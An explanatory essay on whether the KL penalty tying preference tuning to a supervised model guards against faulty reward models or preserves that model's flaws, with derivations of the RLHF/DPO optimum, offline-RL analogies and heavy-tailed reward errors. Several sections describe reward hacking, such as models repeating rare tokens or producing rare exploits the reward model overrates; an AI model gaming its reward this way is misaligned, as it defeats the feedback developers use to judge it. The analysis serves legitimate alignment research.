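# Does Anchoring Preference Tuning to a Supervised Model Protect It or Lock In Its Flaws?

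## How preference tuning is tied to a supervised model

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. By this stage the model has normally learned to imitate example responses, and it is called the supervised model. People, or an AI system standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the judges preferred. Most methods penalize the new model for drifting away from the supervised one. This penalty can guard against bad feedback, but it can also preserve the supervised model's own mistakes. Both effects follow from the same short formula, and researchers disagree about which one dominates.

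### From demonstrations to a reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a large body of text, most of which does not resemble a helpful answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* with a three-step method that turned OpenAI's model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT.

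The team first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers to about 13,000 of them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, to predict which responses they preferred. The final step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model to increase its score minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model.

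To get from rankings to numbers, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model. It says that the chance of a judge preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.

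This recipe uses the supervised model in four ways. It generated most of the responses that the contractors compared. The reward model began as a copy of it with the last layer removed, and the model tuned with PPO began as a full copy. A frozen copy served as the reference model from which the penalty measures drift. Only this last use is the anchor in dispute, so if a developer removes the penalty, the supervised model still has influence through the other three.

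### What imitation leaves behind

Supervised training raises the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote, given the tokens before it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this can teach a model anything a person can demonstrate, but not what a person can only judge. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) identified two more specific problems in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The training objective treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same sort of error, and it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

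Suppose a model's demonstrations include a confident answer to an obscure historical question, full of dates that the human author looked up. If the model didn't learn those dates in pretraining, it can't learn to derive the answer, but it can learn to give obscure questions fluent replies with dates in them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes how factual demonstrations teach a manner of answering while also requiring particular facts, so a model that lacks the facts learns to produce plausible claims instead. The training also affects when the model answers at all, and how confidently. *PRISM* (2026) reviews controlled studies that support this account, including one by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which models became more likely to make things up as they learned unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning.

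This habit of bluffing is a supervised flaw, meaning a behaviour that the supervised model makes likely even though an available alternative is better by the true reward. The true reward is the quality that developers want the feedback to capture, as opposed to the number the reward model returns. Here the available alternative is to say that it doesn't know the date, which the model already does some of the time. The model's ignorance of the dates is not itself a supervised flaw, because reweighting its existing responses can't supply them.

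### Measuring drift

The penalty needs a number for how far the tuned model has moved, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi$ for the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. For a single prompt,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose that only two responses to an obscure question are possible, a confident guess and an admission of ignorance, and that the reference model guesses 90% of the time. Preference tuning produces a model that does each half the time. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is

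$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

The unit is the nat. A model identical to the reference would score zero.

The measure is not symmetric, which is one reason mathematicians don't count it as a true distance. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.37. The order used here, with the tuned model first, is the common one in preference tuning. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this order penalizes a model most heavily for putting a lot of probability where the reference model put little. In the example, a tuned model that always admits ignorance has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30, while one that always guesses has a divergence of $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.11. If the reference model never admitted ignorance, any tuned model that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence.

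Real models have too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers sample responses from the tuned model and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which gives the same quantity in expectation. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token.

### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning then maximises expected reward minus the penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

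The penalty strength β multiplies the divergence, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference. Some papers instead put the coefficient on the reward, where it equals 1/β and a larger value lets the model move further from the reference. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the best model unchanged. The same β may therefore allow very different amounts of movement in different papers.

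This objective has an exact solution, which several lines of work reached independently of language models. The derivation below follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Write the divergence out, divide through by −β, and the maximisation turns into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

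The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The expression to minimise is now $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

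The formula takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales the results so they sum to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". In the earlier example, the model bluffs 90% of the time. If admitting ignorance earns one unit more reward than guessing, the optimal tuned model with β at 1 admits ignorance 23% of the time, up from 10%. With the same verdict from the judges, the figure is 45% with β at 0.5 and 86% with β at 0.25.

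If two responses earn equal reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however good it is, because the reward only scales the reference probability.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty helps define the target as well as restraining the optimiser. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several that tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, so it is separate from errors in the feedback.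 They concede that one might want only the best output for tasks such as translation, but they think the full distribution is still useful there, for instance for measuring the model's uncertainty.

Training may end before the model reaches the optimum given by the formula. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a test with a known reward to estimate the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence, and compared it with what PPO achieved. PPO still fell significantly short after two million training samples, but longer training largely closed the gap. A tuned model may therefore resemble its supervised starting point partly because training ended early, and not only because of the penalty weighted by β.

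### The same anchor inside DPO

Rafailov and colleagues used the optimum to do away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The trick is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

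$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there it cancels. What remains is the probability of the judge's choice, written in terms of the two language models alone. Put the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss. For one pair, it is

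$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $m$ is the tuned model's margin, meaning the log-probability it gives the preferred response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The reference model enters only through $m_{\text{ref}}$, the reference margin, which is the same difference calculated from the reference model's probabilities. This margin is fixed for each pair. For the bluffing model it is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or −2.20, which is negative because the reference model finds the rejected response more likely. The loss depends on how far the tuned model has moved from this margin, not on which response it now finds more likely. At the first step the two models are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair, including those the reference model already ranks correctly.

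The DPO loss has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. This is correct, but the equivalence with KL-constrained training holds only at the optimum. A real dataset contains a few responses to each prompt, and the loss never computes a divergence over the other possible responses.

The reference model in DPO need not be the model that wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised model that wrote them if developers have it. No such model existed for their dialogue experiments, so they made one by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only the preferred responses. Their summarisation data came from a supervised model similar, but not identical, to their own.

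### Where the penalty came from

The idea came from a branch of control theory and entered the training of sequence models through work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. The team then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward based on textbook rules of composition and a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network. They did not fully trust either the rules, which are incomplete, or the data, which can be biased. They divide the reward by a coefficient $c$, which plays the same role as β.

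Repetition fell to almost nothing by the team's measure in all three versions of the method, and listeners rated all three above the original. Melodies lost 100 points for each excessive repeat but earned only 3 for having a unique highest or lowest note. Jaques and colleagues think this small reward is probably why that property did not improve. One version still produced audible runs of repeated notes. They suspect the cause is the original network's strong tendency to repeat notes, because that version mixes the original probabilities directly into its choices.

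Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a pretrained language model with a reward learned from human comparisons. They gave it three purposes: to keep the outputs varied, to keep the model within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in tasks where people judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. In some runs they adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. For summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues measured divergence from a supervised model trained on human-written summaries, and kept the first two purposes. By 2022 Ouyang and colleagues gave only one purpose, to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", which happens when a high score stops reflecting real quality. Lambert's textbook still lists the penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026, although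 many recipes for training models on reasoning and tool use now omit it.

Of these purposes, only coherence in the style tasks depends on the supervised model being right. The others depend on the reward being unreliable far from that model, and on variety having some value. But the penalty applies equally to the reference model's flaws and strengths. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the gender biases of their preference-tuned models correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models. The large tuned models looked much like the originals sampled at a lower temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest outputs. This is roughly what the formula predicts for a habit that the reward neither encourages nor discourages, but the comparison did not vary β,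 so it can't show how much of the inheritance was due to the penalty.

The KL penalty does not depend on the true reward. If the supervised model bluffs nine times in ten and also writes grammatical sentences nine times in ten, the penalty for reversing either habit is the same. This resistance to change is useful when the reward model is wrong, but it hinders correction when the supervised model has ranked a pair of responses wrongly. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on which of the two models is wrong more often, and on which prompts.

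## The view that the penalty keeps training where feedback can be trusted

On the protective view, the reward model is less reliable than the supervised model once training moves away from the supervised model's usual responses. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that mostly came from the supervised model, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and preference tuning produces different text by design. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this shift as a central concern of the method, because a learned reward scores responses from a model whose distribution keeps changing during training.

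Scores are imperfect even on familiar responses. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70%. Much of that shortfall reflects disagreement among people, since the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The errors can be much stranger on unfamiliar text. Lambert gives the example of models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model's training makes such repetition score higher. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the tuned model's scores rise on new prompts as well as old ones, but they no longer track quality.

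Optimisation makes such errors matter more. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of response more likely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) say the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage by keeping the tuned model near the responses on which the reward model was trained. They also prove that the penalty can fail to do this, but the case for using it is strong. Researchers in another field had already encountered the same problem.

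### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner has a fixed record of actions and outcomes, such as hospital data or driving logs, and can't try new actions. The policy that produced the record is called the behaviour policy.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed how badly standard methods can do here. In one experiment, two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot for a million steps, using the same algorithm and the same data. The only difference was that one agent chose the actions that generated the data, while the other just learned from them. The second agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from a trained expert. The learner soon drifted towards actions the expert never took, its estimates of their value diverged, and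 it failed to learn the task.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error, meaning an unrealistic value estimate for an action that the data barely cover. The data may include nothing near the action, or too few examples to show what usually follows it. Even with enough data, the fitting procedure gives most weight to what the behaviour policy did often, which may not be what the new policy does. Even if the errors don't lean upward on average, a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated ones. An agent that collects its own data then tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action, so the error remains.

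To address this, they trained a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, then chose the highest-valued action among small variations on its proposals. They proved that, in environments without randomness, a simple version of this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data.

### Pessimism and coverage

Later theory explained how much a cautious learner can achieve. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a row of slot machines, or "arms". The best arm always pays 0.5. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.25. Suppose the record contains a thousand pulls of the best arm and one pull of another arm, which happened to pay out. A learner that picks the arm with the highest recorded average will choose the lucky one.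 With ten bad arms tried once each, the chance that at least one pays out is 94%, and a language model has far more than ten possible responses.

Pessimism means scoring poorly observed actions low, so that uncertainty counts against them. The learner subtracts a penalty $b(a)$ from the average reward $\hat r(a)$ of each action and picks the highest result:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \big[\hat r(a) - b(a)\big], \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

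Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the record contains action $a$, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. With two arms and δ = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.06 for the arm with a thousand pulls and 2.04 for the arm with one. The scores become 0.44 and −1.04, so the learner correctly picks the arm with a thousand pulls.

The guarantee applies to more than the best arm. For any action that makes up at least one in $C$ of the $N$ records, the learner's expected shortfall against that action is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C \log(2N|\mathcal{A}|)/N}$, which shrinks as $N$ grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues write that the method can compete with "any covered target policy". Earlier guarantees generally needed data that covered every policy the learner might consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes needing good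 coverage of only a single policy as the main gain from pessimism.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, had already analysed a similar method for tasks with many steps. They separate two reasons why a learner falls short. The first, which they call spurious correlation, is that it may choose an action because of an error in the same data it used to estimate the action's value, as with the lucky arm. The second is that the data may not cover what the best policy would do. A suitable penalty eliminates the spurious correlation, but no algorithm can eliminate the gap in coverage. A cautious learner can lose out as a result, because a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory.

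In the slot-machine problem, a very heavy penalty on uncertainty makes the learner choose whichever arm appears most often in the record, which is pure imitation. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that imitation works extremely well when the best arm makes up more than half of the record, but can fail completely when it makes up less. They also prove that no single penalty weight is best in both situations. With two or more contexts, a setting closer to a language model answering different prompts, they found that one pessimistic method adapts to the quality of the data. However, that method counts how often each action appears in each context, and the KL penalty has no such counts.

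### How far the analogy carries

The setting resembles preference tuning in that the comparisons are a fixed dataset and the supervised model, like a behaviour policy, wrote most of the responses in it. If nobody collects new comparisons during training, a response's inflated score stays inflated no matter how often the tuned model produces that response.

But the robot's errors also compound. This kind of learner estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next action, which is called bootstrapping, so an error at one step spreads to earlier ones. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* identifies this as a key source of instability. Little of this compounding occurs in the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, where each episode ends after a single scored response.

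Preference tuning with PPO also samples fresh responses during training. Kwa and colleagues note that this lets it estimate accurately which responses earn more reward, but the reward itself is still wrong in places. A fresh sample shows how the reward model scores a new response, but only a person can show whether that score is right. Developers can pay for new comparisons on the tuned model's outputs, while someone working from old hospital records can't. So the penalty is partly a substitute for more labelling.

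Both penalties discourage rarely seen behaviour. If they didn't, I would expect the analogy to be weakest at the penalty itself.

The pessimist's $b(a)$ measures how little can be learned about an action from the data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. The KL penalty depends instead on how rare a response is under the reference model. A few hundred new comparisons of an unusual style of answer would make the reward model better at scoring that style, but the KL penalty on it would stay the same. A confident bluff may also be common in the supervised model's output and still fool judges who don't look up the dates, and the penalty doesn't protect against that error. Jin and colleagues stress that their guarantee doesn't require the learned policy to stay close to the behaviour policy.

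*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also aims to keep training where the reward model is accurate, but it does not use rarity to judge where that is. It derives a link between the reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the solution that training reaches, meaning how little the objective changes when the model's parameters do. Its method steers training towards flatter solutions, and it did better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments. This suggests that staying close to a reference model is only one way to keep training where the reward is accurate.

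### A one-in-a-million exploit

The formula for the optimal tuned model shows how much protection a given β provides. Suppose the reference model produces some exploit once in a million responses. The reward model scores all ordinary responses equally and correctly, but scores the exploit 1 higher even though it is no better. The odds that the optimal tuned model produces the exploit rather than an ordinary response are then $10^{-6} \times e^{1/\beta}$.

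| β | Odds of the exploit against ordinary responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an occasional exploit into almost the only thing the model writes. An exploit with reference probability $p$ and reward error $\Delta$ is as likely as all ordinary responses combined at roughly $\beta = \Delta / \log(1/p)$. Here $p$ is the combined probability of all the responses that share the error. If a hundred strings trigger it, each with probability one in a million, they outnumber ordinary responses by about two to one even at β = 0.1.

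Now suppose the rare response is a real improvement, such as an unusually clear explanation, and the reward model correctly scores it 1 higher. The table stays the same because the formula contains only the reference probability and the score. A β that holds the exploit to 2% of responses therefore also holds the improvement to 2%.

Practical penalties are often weaker than those in the table. Ouyang and colleagues used a default β of 0.02, at which an error of 1 would dominate for any exploit with a combined reference probability above about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. But training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Their standard run for a small model used about 256,000 responses, and a model that stayed at its starting point would have a 23% chance of producing a one-in-a-million exploit at least once in that many attempts. At such settings, some of the protection probably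 comes from limited search rather than from the penalty, and limited search also makes rare improvements harder to find.

### The supervised model as a prior

The Bayesian reading gives a different reason to trust the anchor. If the supervised model is a prior and the reward is evidence, ignoring the prior would be a mistake even if the developer expects no particular exploit. A single reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons shouldn't outweigh everything the language model learned from text.

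The Bradley-Terry model makes it possible to say how much weight the evidence gets. In that model, $e^{r_1 - r_2}$ is the odds that a judge prefers the first response to the second. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \big(\text{odds that a judge prefers } y_1\big)^{1/\beta}$$

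Lowering β from 1 to 0.05 counts the reward model's score twenty times instead of once, as if twenty independent judges had agreed, although every count carries the same model's errors. The exploit's lead of 1 is weak evidence at β = 1, where it corresponds to odds of only 2.7 to 1, but lowering β to 0.05 raises those odds to the twentieth power. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

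Korbak also presented the argument in a forum post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, which maintains that the penalty is principled and not a hack. One commenter disagreed, saying developers should work out what they want, including variety, and put it in the reward. This commenter saw staying close to the original distribution as a shortcut, useful mainly for keeping the model exploring and for changing it slowly enough that the reward model could keep up. Another replied that developers may never get good feedback on complex matters, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data is then an important defence against optimising bad feedback.

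They disagree about whether feedback will eventually become good enough to trust on its own. The supervised model, which serves as the prior, also has to be reliable enough to justify the weight it is given. It estimates what a demonstrator would write, which is good evidence about grammar and relevance but much weaker evidence about whether a date is correct.

### Keeping abilities that the reward does not measure

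A reward rarely covers everything worth keeping. The forum post describes a model that received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". Extra mentions added nothing to the reward, but without a penalty the model still learned to repeat the word as often as possible. A KL penalty discourages such a collapse, and Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving the original model's fluency and variety.

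It is less clear that the penalty preserves skills on other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that preference tuning made their models worse at several standard language tests, a decline they call an alignment tax. They tried to counter it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates. The scores below are for their largest models, and both PPO columns include the KL penalty. "Few-shot" means the prompt included worked examples.

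| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (few-shot) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages (few-shot) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (few-shot) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| DROP (no examples) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Adding pretraining text reversed most of the few-shot losses. The team tested whether a stronger penalty could do the same by raising β on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Even at 2.0, a hundred times the default, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. Results were similar when GPT-3 replaced the supervised model as the reference. With pretraining text, the team found a setting that reversed the losses on both tests and reduced the reward only slightly.

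One likely reason is that trainers compute the penalty only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning. It restrains how the model answers customers' requests but affects its behaviour on reading tests only indirectly. Pretraining text exercises a much wider range of skills. The last row of the table also shows that, without worked examples, most of the loss on DROP happened during supervised training. An anchor to the supervised model can't restore an ability that model has already lost.

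Other developers had better results with the penalty. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, found that a KL penalty adequately protected common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension with the reward model used there. The finding did not extend to tests strictly about code or mathematics, and the Qwen team also mixed in pretraining updates.

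### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested the protective argument mathematically. They write the measured reward $U$ as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$, and ask what happens to $V$ when training maximises $U$ under a KL penalty. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Heavy tails let a model raise its average score while incurring little penalty, by behaving like the reference model nearly all the time and very occasionally producing a response with an enormous error.

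A model could achieve an average gain of 10 by producing an error of 1,000 once in every 100 responses, or an error of 1,000,000 once in every 100,000. The table gives the approximate divergence each strategy needs, first for a heavy-tailed reference distribution, where the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and then for a light-tailed one, where it is $e^{-t}$.

| Strategy | Divergence with a heavy tail | Divergence with a light tail |
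|---|---|---|
| Error of 1,000, once in 100 responses | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Error of 1,000,000, once in 100,000 responses | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the same gain requires less divergence as the errors get rarer and larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy may be no better than the reference model by the true reward. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising β doesn't rule it out, because there is almost no divergence to penalize. The formula for the optimum also fails, since the sum $Z(x)$ is infinite.

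With a light tail, a limit on divergence also limits the average reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true quality rises without bound as β falls towards zero, which favours a weak penalty under these conditions.

Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible responses accurately but scores middling ones erratically. Selecting for higher and higher scores will eventually favour middling responses whose scores are too high by chance, even though every error is light-tailed and the errors average zero at each level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation, although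 the reward models they examined in their own work looked light-tailed.

They examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores were roughly normally distributed, while the shape of Starling's distribution was ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference, Starling's scores were also roughly normal. They then used an attack algorithm to search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, which is very little for a divergence from Llama of about 13 nats. This is evidence against a catastrophic exploit in Starling, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed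 error.

The theorem also shows only that disastrous policies exist, which doesn't mean training will find them. A response with a reference probability of one in $10^{18}$ will almost never turn up in a training run. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on training dynamics, and they expect more trouble when developers hold divergence to a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. At a fixed divergence, a model already exploiting the reward may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary responses get worse.

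A bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, but it can introduce other errors. For instance, a trading system with a bounded reward has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with the Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes concentrating probability on very rare responses. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, keeping this divergence within a fixed limit prevents unlimited reward inflation.

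## The view that the penalty carries supervised errors forward

On some prompts, the supervised model is not a better guide than the reward, though the protective view assumes that it usually is. When the supervised model makes a worse answer more likely than a better one, the penalty makes that error harder to correct, even if the feedback is accurate. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated how strong the feedback must be to overcome such an error and measured how often training overcomes it.

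### When feedback reverses a wrong ranking

For a given prompt, a share $a$ of raters prefers the better response $y_w$ to the worse response $y_l$. By the odds formula derived earlier, the tuned model's odds for the better response are the reference model's odds times $\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as long as the data reflect the true share of raters and training reaches the exact optimum.

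Now suppose the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Let $c$ be the size of its error, meaning the log-probability it gives $y_l$ minus the log-probability it gives $y_w$. This is the reference margin with its sign changed. Taking logarithms, and writing $\text{logit}(a)$ for $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\text{logit}(a)}{\beta} - c$$

The tuned model therefore ranks the pair correctly only if $\beta < \text{logit}(a)/c$.

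If 70% of raters prefer the better answer, the logit is 0.85. A reference model that favours the worse answer 20 to 1 has an error of log 20, or 3.0 nats, so β must be below about 0.28 for the tuned model to favour the better answer. Feedback still helps at a larger β. If these two responses are the only possible ones and β is 0.5, the better one's share rises from 5% to 21%, though the model still usually gives the worse one.

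The table shows the value β must stay below for the ranking to reverse. The first row uses the odds of the bluffing model described earlier.

| Reference model's error | 60% of raters agree | 70% agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 (2.2 nats) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 20 to 1 (3.0 nats) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 30 nats | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.073 |

An error of 30 nats means that the reference model assigns the worse response about ten trillion times the probability of the better one. Long responses can easily differ by this much, because thirty extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1 are enough. At β = 0.1, which several of the experiments below use, preference tuning would not reverse this ranking even if 90% of raters chose the better response.

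### Gaps between texts and gaps between behaviours

Some gaps are far larger than 30 nats. In one conversation from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a user says they will look up reviews of a privacy service. The rater preferred a long paragraph of further advice to the reply "You're welcome." The reference model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia, gave the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher than the long one. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability and makes the reference model look worse at ranking.

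Any particular long paragraph is improbable, however good it is, so a gap of 458 nats between two texts doesn't mean the model has a flaw of that size. The user's experience depends on how often the model gives some useful advice rather than just acknowledging the message.

The odds formula also applies to groups of responses if every response in a group earns the same reward. $c$ is then the logarithm of the ratio between the groups' total probabilities. If a model gives a brief acknowledgement nine times in ten, the gap between doing so and not doing so is only 2.2 nats, even if two particular texts are hundreds of nats apart. Consistent feedback across many responses may therefore change a behaviour at a β that would leave many individual pairs in the wrong order.

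### The loss that a correct ranking requires

Chen and colleagues also show why a falling DPO loss can hide uncorrected rankings. Let $m$ be the tuned model's margin on a pair, so that the ranking is correct when $m$ is at least zero. The loss on that pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta(m + c))$, which falls as $m$ rises. Setting $m$ to zero gives their Theorem 4.1, which says that the ranking is correct if and only if

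$$\text{loss} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Training starts with a loss of 0.693 on every pair. With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall to the following values before the ranking is correct:

| Reference model's error $c$ | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 |
| 3 nats | 0.554 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 |
| 30 nats | 0.049 |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 |

For a pair with an error of 30 nats, the loss could fall by 90% and the tuned model would still prefer the worse response. A smaller β brings the loss needed to reverse that preference closer to 0.693, but the model's margin must still move by the same 30 nats.

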